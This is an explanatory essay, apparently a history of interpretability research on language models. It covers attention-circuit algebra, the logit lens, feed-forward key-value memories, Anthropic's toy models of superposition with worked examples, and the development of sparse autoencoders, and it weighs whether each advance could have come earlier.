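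Elhage and colleagues expected to return to studying neurons one by one in the MLP layers, as in the earlier work on image models. They could write down the weights from tokens to neurons, and from the last layer's neurons to the logits, but they couldn't make sense of most neurons. Most of the ones they could understand were about 5 percent of the way through a model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

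MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The new algebra could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads also interact with those layers. The team suspected that superposition made the MLP layers hard to explain, which is how *Zoom In* had accounted for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. In a 2023 update to the paper, Olah wrote that they had been relieved when another group also found typical language-model neurons to be polysemantic.

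### Others worked on the same sum

Other people had already used the residual stream's structure. In 2020 nostalgebraist, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the "logit lens". A model normally multiplies only its final vector by W_U. The lens also multiplies the vectors from earlier layers by W_U, which shows how the model's guess at the next word develops. Nostalgebraist had noticed the effect while working with GPT-2 and had not seen it described elsewhere. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for some other models, and that a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers.

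The logit lens shows the running total after each layer, while Elhage and colleagues examined the separate contributions to it. They acknowledged the lens as earlier work on the same linear structure. Zeyu Yun and colleagues, who tried dictionary learning on a transformer in 2021, also noted that each layer's output is a sum of earlier contributions.

A group based mainly in Tel Aviv had meanwhile studied the very layers that stopped the Anthropic team. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used another name for MLP layers and wrote one as

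FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a "key", a pattern that the layer compares with the incoming vector. The corresponding row of V is a "value", which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to how closely the vector matches the key. Each pair is one neuron, whose input weights are the key and whose output weights are the value. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.

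Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one repeated pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows. The team then converted each value into scores for possible next words, using the same multiplication as the logit lens. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring word matched the word that followed its key's top example up to 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. The rate was close to zero in the lower ten layers.

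These results are weaker than the name "memories" suggests. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, so most of these neurons probably had several meanings. Geva and colleagues also looked only at the strongest activations, which can make a neuron's meaning look simpler than it is, as the curve detectors had shown. A layer typically used hundreds of its 4,096 memories at once, and in at least 68 percent of cases its top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory. The idea has lasted, though, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features from the tool that Anthropic later used on the same layers.

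According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the analogy in 2017, and other researchers built on it in 2019.

### What came from the image work

*transformer circuits*, a post about the new project's launch, quotes a summary that describes the project as "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread". The new project kept the earlier one's aim and standard of evidence. Both tried to recover the procedure that a network follows, whereas most earlier studies of attention had described patterns in what heads attend to. Some of the same people worked on both projects, including Olah, who led the new one, developed its basic ideas and discovered induction heads.

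One idea from the image work, that a weight can be understood only by knowing what it connects, comes closer to being a component. In an attention-only transformer, every path starts and ends at tokens, whose meanings are already known, and multiplying out the matrices links input tokens directly to output tokens. Elhage and colleagues cited the image work for the problem of putting weights in context, but their solution depends on the transformer's design.

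The algebra uses no features, circuits or measurements from InceptionV1. Someone who had never read the Circuits thread could define the QK and OV matrices, expand the paths and understand the result. Elhage and colleagues said that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and Dong and colleagues had already derived the same path expansion in a study of what transformers can express. The image work was therefore mainly a motive for the transformer work, though a strong one. Other researchers had access to the same mathematics, but Olah's group used it to look for algorithms in the weights.

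The two transformer papers are much more closely linked. Olsson and colleagues took their explanation of induction heads from the first paper and designed the mixed keys around it. When they removed a head, they kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed, which is possible only because where a head attends is separate from what it copies. But the papers appeared eleven weeks apart, and the first already announced the second, so the work overlapped. Some of it could also have been done without the algebra, since Lieberum found likely induction heads using only repeated tokens and a public model.

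The main outside input was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The team trained its own toy models, which were small enough that a well-equipped laboratory could probably have made them by 2018 or 2019. The question about in-context learning came from larger models, since researchers had noticed the ability in GPT-2 in 2019 and it became a major topic with GPT-3 in 2020. Testing it across model sizes required models of up to 13 billion parameters, which most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped to build, and software for inspecting them. The algebra and the toy induction head could therefore have come perhaps two or three years earlier if someone had looked for them, but the large-model study could not have come much earlier.

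The framework grew out of about a year of conversation and experiment among four researchers, who spent some of that time finding the right way to describe a transformer. Catherine Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and heads, work that a larger team could have divided up. Nelson Elhage found neurons that seemed to delete information from the residual stream, which helped the group to think of the stream as a channel that carries information between layers. More people would have made such observations sooner, but someone would still have had to work out what they had in common.

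## The theory of superposition, 2022

Anthropic's researchers suspected that superposition made the neurons of language models hard to explain, but as far as they knew, nobody had unambiguously shown a network storing more features than it has neurons. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a proposed set of directions against. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

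### The model

Each input is a list of n numbers, and each number represents one feature, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text. A feature has probability S of being absent, in which case its number is 0. Otherwise its number is a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity of the data, so when S is 0.95, each feature is active in 5 percent of inputs.

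The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights whose column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b holds one adjustable number, called a bias, for each feature. Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two of these directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them if the vectors have length 1.

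Training reduces the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. In a real model, a feature that improves many predictions would have high importance.

Without the ReLU, the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues adapted a 2014 analysis of linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

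Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the error when one active feature makes another seem active. It grows with any overlap, positive or negative. A linear network therefore keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is active, because the network sets the resulting negative numbers to zero.

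### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose the network has to store five equally important features in two numbers. It can place five vectors of length 1 at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others are absent, the reconstruction works as follows:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Overlap | After ReLU | After ReLU, with a bias of −0.31 |
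|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the interference with features 3 and 4, and the negative bias removes the rest. The bias also weakens the true signal from 1 to 0.69. Making all five vectors about 20 percent longer, with a bias of −0.45, restores the signal to exactly 1 and keeps the other outputs at zero. But a feature with a value of 0.5 then comes out as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 comes out as zero. The trained networks had a compromise between the two, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

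The arrangement fails when certain pairs of features are active together. Without a bias, if features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, each is reconstructed as 0.19, while feature 2, which is inactive, is reconstructed as 0.62. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, exactly one of the five is active in about 20 percent of inputs, and two or more are active in about 2 percent. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81 percent of inputs, and the pentagon is a poor choice.

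The same reasoning works for any number of features. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by how many features are active:

L = (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ + … + (1 − S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + Sⁿ L₀

Here Lₖ is, up to constant factors, the loss on inputs with k active features. As S approaches 1, the terms with several active features shrink fastest. L₀ only penalizes positive biases. So L₁ mostly determines how the features are arranged, and negative overlaps between features do not increase L₁.

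When the five features differed in importance, the network stored more of them as sparsity increased. With no sparsity, it stored only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

### Abrupt changes and regular shapes

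The switch from one arrangement to another is easiest to calculate for two features stored in a single number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then reads a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of p, so superposition is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 instead of 0.1. A linear readout of h can account for at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

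Elhage and colleagues tested the two-feature case by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature was either ignored, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp. They called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. In their simplified calculation, the best arrangement switches suddenly because the loss of one solution rises above that of another.

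Several outside researchers commented on the paper. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found that one of the boundaries was gradual. He also found another arrangement, in which the two directions nearly coincide. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into regular shapes. The team measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

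Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, which is two dimensions shared among five features. Across many networks the values clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how points that repel each other will settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues warned that this pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

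Real features are also not independent, whereas most of the toy model's features were. In smaller experiments, features that tended to occur together pointed at right angles to each other when the model had enough dimensions, and in neighbouring directions when it didn't. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

### Neurons that mix features

The first model has no neurons in the sense of the earlier circuits work, because the individual numbers in its hidden vector h, like those in a residual stream, have no special meaning. The team therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of every feature, with a ReLU on its hidden layer that makes the individual hidden neurons meaningful.

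Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The networks had 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features separately, but the data had 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, first a few neurons and then all of them became polysemantic. The networks still computed useful approximations, so superposition can support calculation as well as storage.

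Like real networks, those in the intermediate range had both clean and polysemantic neurons, and many of their neurons responded most strongly to one main feature and more weakly to others. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. The theory offers an explanation, since later layers represent rarer features (a dog's floppy ear is rarer than an edge), and rarer features are easier to store in superposition.

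Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in some small networks, but did not claim to have found it in a real model. They called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real models. Their evidence about larger networks was that the theory agreed with earlier observations of polysemantic neurons. They expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to generalize, but were much less sure about the geometry.

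### Compressed sensing and sparse coding

Mathematicians already knew that a long list of numbers, most of them zero, can often be recovered from a much shorter list. The paper cites work from 2005 and 2006 in the field that studies this, compressed sensing. If at most k of the n numbers in the long list are nonzero, recovering them requires a shorter list whose length grows at least in proportion to k log(n/k).

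In the toy model, the number of active features grows with the total, and the limit becomes

m ≥ C × n × (1 − S) × log(1 / (1 − S))

for some constant C. For a given sparsity, then, doubling the dimensions at most doubles the number of features. Making features ten times rarer, from 1 percent of inputs to 0.1 percent, raises the limit on features per dimension nearly sevenfold.

Compressed sensing algorithms have an advantage over the toy network because they search for the sparsest list that fits the measurements, while the network has only one multiplication and a ReLU. According to Shi and colleagues, a fixed linear readout that must work for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of k. A sparse search needs a width roughly proportional to k.

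These algorithms also assume that the directions are known. When they are not, the task is to find, from many examples of h, a set of directions such that each example is a sum of only a few of them. This is called sparse coding, or dictionary learning, and neuroscientists were applying it to natural images in the 1990s.

### Three strategies

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to list every feature in a model. Such a list would be a large step towards showing that a model has no circuit for, say, deliberate deception, and would help researchers find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They described three ways to make such a list possible.

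One strategy was to build models without superposition. Superposition was easy to remove from the toy models by adding a penalty proportional to the size of the hidden activations, though the networks then made larger errors. Removing it from a large language model would probably hurt performance a lot, since such models store information about people mentioned less than once in a million tokens and would lose room for many features this rare. The team thought the loss might be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only a few blocks of neurons for each token and so can have more neurons in total. Anthropic had tried a milder version of this strategy earlier in 2022 with an activation function called SoLU, which did not eliminate superposition.

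Another was to train a model normally and recover its features afterwards by dictionary learning. If H is a table of activations, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, the aim is to find

H ≈ AB

where each row of B is a feature direction and A, which records how active each feature is in each example, is mostly zeros. This leaves the model's performance untouched. But nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and the scale was daunting. For a large language model the team imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, with perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

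The third approach was to combine the two, by changing the model enough to make its features easier to recover without removing superposition entirely. Reducing superposition slightly would probably barely raise the loss, because training settles at the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect.

### Does the theory describe language models?

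After 2022 some researchers began to use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 post, argues that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity people observe. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features each have their own neuron and their directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

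The post describes several ways in which this could happen in practice. Training may settle on a slightly untidy solution, or a network may use one neuron for two features that usually occur together. Some calculations also mix their inputs. A network can multiply x by y using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and a researcher who tests x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both. In a 2024 study that Shi and colleagues review, random starting weights were enough to make a neuron polysemantic even when every feature could have had its own. The post still concludes that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models.

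The distinction affects which tool will work. If features are only rotated, finding the right rotation recovers all of them, but if there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can do so and researchers need a larger dictionary. Finding interpretable features with a dictionary doesn't prove the theory, because dictionary learning can find them without superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point and still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

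The 2024 post also questions the toy model's loss, which penalizes even tiny positive interference. Real networks may learn to ignore small values. In the pentagon, a rule that set values below 0.4 to zero and left larger ones unchanged would remove the interference of 0.31 without weakening the full signal. The post cites a 2024 result in which autoencoders with this kind of rule worked better on a language model, though the researchers who obtained it did not interpret it that way.

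The toy experiments mostly packed the directions of unrelated features as far apart as possible. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that language models may instead place related features close together because their meanings overlap. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence for this from a fairly small set of features for which people had rated the meanings of words. If this holds more widely, it would be a mistake to treat all overlap as noise, because some of it carries useful information about how concepts relate. The evidence does not show that models have fewer features than the theory assumes. Shi and colleagues also cite studies in which a single concept occupies several dimensions or follows a curve, which the picture of one direction per feature leaves out.

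Some of the most direct support comes from how models improve with size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a similar toy model with 10,240 features. When the network stored many more features than it had dimensions (m), its loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, so doubling m about halved the loss. A possible geometric reason is that the squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions averages at least about 1/m. Shi and colleagues report that fits to real language models support the connection between superposition and scaling, but that its mechanism is not yet established. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a law of this form could have other causes.

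### Could it have been written in 2020?

Very little in the 2022 paper needed anything from 2021 or 2022. The pentagon network has ten weights and five biases, and even the network with 400 features has about 12,000 weights, while InceptionV1 has millions. Some of the networks were hard to optimize, and for one set of results the team trained 1,000 copies of each and kept the best, but the copies could be trained in parallel. The mathematics of compressed sensing was at least fifteen years old, and *Zoom In* had already named superposition in March 2020.

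The idea of superposition predates *Zoom In*, which Elhage and colleagues gave as its source in the first version of their 2022 paper. In a later revision, they credited Sanjeev Arora and colleagues with suggesting that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of one vector per meaning, and Gabriel Goh with extending this to other kinds of data.

The work also went quickly once someone had posed the question. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI used their own code to reproduce the main results from an early draft before publication. The two OpenAI researchers said their reproduction took "very little fuss".

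None of the equations use the transformer framework from 2021. The transformer work mainly made the problem more urgent, because polysemantic neurons had only slowed the image work but left the team unable to explain most of the MLP layers in transformers. It also gave the theory another observation to explain, that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. A paper in 2020 would have lacked that observation but could have used the image model InceptionV1. The toy models could probably have appeared about two years earlier if someone had thought the question urgent enough.

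It is less clear whether the next step needed this paper. One could argue that it did, because the paper explained why it should be possible to recover features at all. Before it, a researcher who found overlapping directions in a model's activations could not tell whether the network used them or they were just a convenient description. In the toy models, the network does use the overlapping directions, and the analysis shows how rare features must be for this to work. Researchers could also use the toy models to test recovery methods against known answers. According to the revised paper, Lee Sharkey and colleagues soon had preliminary success extracting the features of toy models with a sparse autoencoder.

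However, compressed sensing had already explained why sparsity makes recovery possible, and a few researchers had applied dictionary learning to language representations before 2022 without a toy model to justify it. Anyone could also have made a test case by multiplying sparse synthetic data by a random matrix. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote that the toy models created "significant interest" and "triggered efforts to apply dictionary learning". This describes the toy models as a motive for the later work, and the evidence mostly supports that description. Someone who had never read the toy models paper could have defined dictionary learning, run it on a language model and examined the results, though with less reason to expect it to work.

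The paper also left open the hardest part of recovering features. The toy network recovers its features using the same weights that stored them, but a researcher studying a real model has only the activations and must work out the directions from those. Shi and colleagues treat the two as separate problems because several sets of directions may reconstruct the same activations equally well.

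## Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates a model's feature directions from a large sample of its activations. In September and October 2023, two teams reported that SAEs had found understandable features in language models, after a more tentative report in December 2022. But a group at Facebook and Berkeley had done something very similar in March 2021, before Anthropic published either its transformer framework or its theory of superposition. If the later SAE work needed those two papers, it must have needed them for something the 2021 group lacked.

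### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE separately from the model they are studying, which stays fixed. The SAE takes the activations x from one place in the model, for one token, and computes

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which produces a list f of each feature's activity. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has numbers. The decoder, on the second line, approximates x by adding up the features' directions (the columns of W_d) in proportion to their activity. The SAE subtracts the baseline b_d at the start and adds it back at the end, while the bias b_e sets how strong each feature's input must be before the feature switches on.

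Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over millions of examples. The first term is the reconstruction error. With more features than dimensions, there are endless ways to rebuild x, and most of them use a little of nearly every feature, which explains nothing. The second term, called an L1 penalty, adds a cost for every unit of activity, so the loss is lower when a few features account for x. The number λ sets how much activity costs.

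Suppose a dictionary has one feature, λ is 1, the biases are 0 and the activation to rebuild is the number 2. The loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is 1.5. If the activation is only 0.4, the loss is lowest when f is 0. The penalty switches off the weak feature, as intended, but it also makes the strong one look weaker than it is. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could double every direction and halve every f, rebuilding x equally well with half the penalty.

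### A test with known answers

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, first tried the method on artificial data. They picked random directions as features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each data point by adding up a few of them with random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE received only the sums. To score it, they matched each true direction with the closest learned one and averaged the cosines of the angles between them.

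With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all the true directions. This slightly surprised the team, because an SAE might have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions. The result held across almost a tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

The true directions in real models are unknown, so the team needed indirect signs of success, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes learned the same features. On the artificial data, these signs roughly identified the right settings. The team then trained SAEs on the MLP layers of a small six-layer language model, but there dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features. Even the largest dictionary had no unused features, which on the artificial data would have meant that it was still too small. The three published this work as an interim report and did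 not claim to have found the model's features.

The post also offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many readers made too much of it, and said he strongly suspected that the team had not trained those SAEs for long enough. A June 2023 replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, supports his suspicion to some extent, since dictionaries of different sizes did learn similar features on one layer of a small transformer.

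### Descriptions by GPT-4

Sharkey then supervised a project on public models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mostly studied the residual stream. Training each SAE took 5 million to 50 million examples and less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

They judged the features with a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a short description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on each token of other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the third as the letter W and words beginning with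 it. Its description of the second, "actions performed by a subject or object", did not help GPT-3.5 predict the feature's activity.

SAE features scored higher on average than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might partly explain this, because features in later layers may be easiest to understand from the words they make more likely, and GPT-4 did not see those words.

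They also tested whether the model used the features. In one task, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Bob". They ran the model on a second sentence with a different name in place of Bob's, copied the activity of a few features from that run into the run on the first sentence, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards those for the second sentence. Changing a few SAE features moved the predictions as far as changing a larger number of directions from principal component analysis, one of the older methods.

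Cunningham and colleagues also traced one small circuit. They started from a feature in the last layer that makes a closing parenthesis more likely, and removed features from the layer before, one at a time, to find which ones made it fire. Repeating this layer by layer gave a tree of causes.

The SAE's reconstructions still left out much of the model's information. Replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, so the model typically gave the correct next token about five-eighths as much probability as before. SAEs also worked less well on MLP layers, where many of the dictionary's features never became active.

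### One layer, 512 neurons

Anthropic's 2021 analysis of transformers had stopped at MLP layers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) returned to these layers. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of the neurons' activations and focused on the one with 4,096.

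One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98 percent when the feature is strongly active and falls to 25 percent when it is barely active. Anyone looking only at neurons would have missed the feature, because when the team searched the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, they found Arabic script in only one example, for a single neuron.

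An SAE learns only from activations, so its features might describe patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. To check this for the Arabic feature, the team intervened on it. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and forcing it to a high value changed the model's text in the expected way. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature.

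Bricken and colleagues had chosen the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to test. For a fairer sample, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He considered weak activations as well as strong ones, because the strongest examples alone can mislead. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis.

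The features also scored better than neurons in automated ratings by Anthropic's model Claude. In one test, Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether the feature or neuron would make a particular token more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

A control experiment showed a weakness in another of the automated tests, in which Claude predicted a feature's activity from its description. The team shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The median score on this test was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features each responded to a single token wherever it appeared. Such features are easy to describe and predict but reveal little about how a model works.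 The real model scored higher on both Jermyn's ratings and the test on output tokens. Cunningham and colleagues had relied mainly on predicted activity, though their experiments on the model's output do not have this problem.

The team also measured how much of the MLP layer the dictionary explained. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent. These figures probably overstate how much the dictionaries explained, since the team found that a transformer trained with a much smaller MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages.

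Features also divided as the dictionary grew. With 512 features, the SAE had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third, which at first puzzled the team, to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Still larger dictionaries had many more base64 features, and one dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. This made the researchers doubt that a model has a definite number of features. It also changed their view of superposition, because related features lay close together, whereas the features in the 2022 toy models had mostly spread out evenly.

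Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on a public one-layer model and also found that many features were interpretable. However, more than half of the features in his dictionary almost never fired, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction, which he couldn't interpret.

### Sparse coding before superposition

The idea of splitting language representations into sparse sums was several years old by then. Early language systems gave each word one vector, which was the same in every sentence. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2015, as did Sanjeev Arora and colleagues in 2018, and Juexiao Zhang and colleagues did similar work in 2019. In one example, the vector for "apple" splits into mobile technology (with a weight of 0.22), fruit (0.16), living things (0.11), desserts (0.09) and a mixture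 of other meanings. According to Bricken and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder to split word vectors in this way.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018. Its subtitle describes a word's representation as "a linear superposition of transformer factors", using "factors" for what others call features. Bruno Olshausen, one of the four researchers, had helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the brain's visual system might work.

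They trained one dictionary on the outputs of all twelve layers to follow each factor through the network. One factor responded to the word "left". In the first layers it fired for any sense of the word, but by the fourth it fired almost only for the verb, as in "she left the room". Its activity separated the verb from other uses of "left" slightly better than a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 percent against 96.3.

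One factor that was harder to anticipate responded to measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, such as inches and then centimetres. None of its 200 strongest examples fitted this pattern in the sixth layer, but 95.5 percent did in the tenth. Another responded to repeated text, whatever the words were. Yun and colleagues said it would be interesting to study how attention produced this behaviour. Anthropic first described induction heads, which complete repeated text, in December of the same year.

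Others noticed the work. The news site Synced (2021) described it on 5 April, days after its release, and Yun and colleagues presented it at a workshop in June with public code. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, written when Anthropic had published dictionary results only on toy models, credwood called it the most promising work in the area and adapted the code to another transformer.

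### What the 2021 paper had and lacked

Yun and colleagues' method resembles an SAE closely. For each activation vector x, they looked for a list of non-negative numbers α that minimized

½ ‖x − Φα‖² + λ (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

where the columns of Φ are the factors' directions. Apart from the factor of one half and the biases, this is the loss of an SAE.

| | Yun and colleagues, March 2021 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 |
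|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, 12 layers | Public models with 70 and 410 million parameters | One-layer transformer |
| Method | Iterative sparse coding | SAE | SAE |
| Training examples | About 40 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Changes made inside the model | None | Features copied between runs or removed | Features removed or forced on |
| Circuits | None | Causes traced back through layers | Effects on the next token, and loops between features |
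| Main purpose | Visualization | Understanding models to reduce risk | Understanding models in terms of features |

The algorithms differ mainly in how they find the feature activities. Yun and colleagues ran a new search for the best α on each batch of 200 examples, taking up to 1,000 steps, while an SAE computes f in one pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and chose the SAE partly because it could handle far more data. They also worried that an iterative search was too powerful, since it might find features in the activations that the model itself couldn't extract. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, so it is less likely to find such features.

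The speed of an SAE matters for billions of examples, but not at the scale of Cunningham and colleagues' work. Yun and colleagues processed about as many examples in two days on one gaming graphics card. People had already used SAEs on word vectors, so a researcher in 2021 who wanted more speed could have borrowed them.

The size of the dictionary is less clear. Yun and colleagues wrote that the number of factors is typically larger than the number of dimensions (768 in BERT), but Bricken and colleagues described the 2021 dictionary as having fewer directions than dimensions. If Bricken and colleagues are right, the 2021 experiment did not test whether BERT represents more features than it has dimensions. A larger dictionary would have required more computing time but no new idea. Small dictionaries can also be informative. Cunningham and colleagues found that features were about as interpretable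 in dictionaries with fewer directions than dimensions as in larger ones.

The lack of causal tests is more serious. Yun and colleagues edited sentences and watched how the factors responded. For example, the activity of a factor for strings of adjectives fell from 9.5 to 5.3 when they hid most of the adjectives, and to 0 for an unrelated sentence. This shows what activates a factor, but not whether BERT uses it. Testing that requires changing the factor inside the model and watching the output. Such a test would have taken a few lines of code, and researchers knew how to do one by 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues changed the internal activations of language models to study gender bias.

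Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper also had no circuits. It followed factors from layer to layer but didn't examine which ones caused which. Circuit analysis is the only area where the transformer framework contributed a method. Bricken and colleagues used its path expansion to calculate how each feature changes the score of every possible next token. But the logit lens had used nearly the same multiplication in 2020, and Cunningham and colleagues found their parenthesis circuit by removing features one at a time, without path expansion.

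Yun and colleagues wanted to see what linguistic patterns a transformer had learned, and succeeded. They had no particular reason to seek a complete list of features or to measure how much of the model their dictionary left out. Cunningham and colleagues shared Anthropic's hope that a complete list could one day help to rule out deception. The parts missing from the reconstruction matter for that purpose, which also gave safety organisations a reason to fund the research.

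### Why it happened in late 2022

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published their post about three months after the toy models paper. They wrote in its first lines that Anthropic's recent results suggested that networks store features in superposition, and that this "motivates the search for a method that can identify those features". Cunningham and colleagues named Sharkey's post as their motivation.

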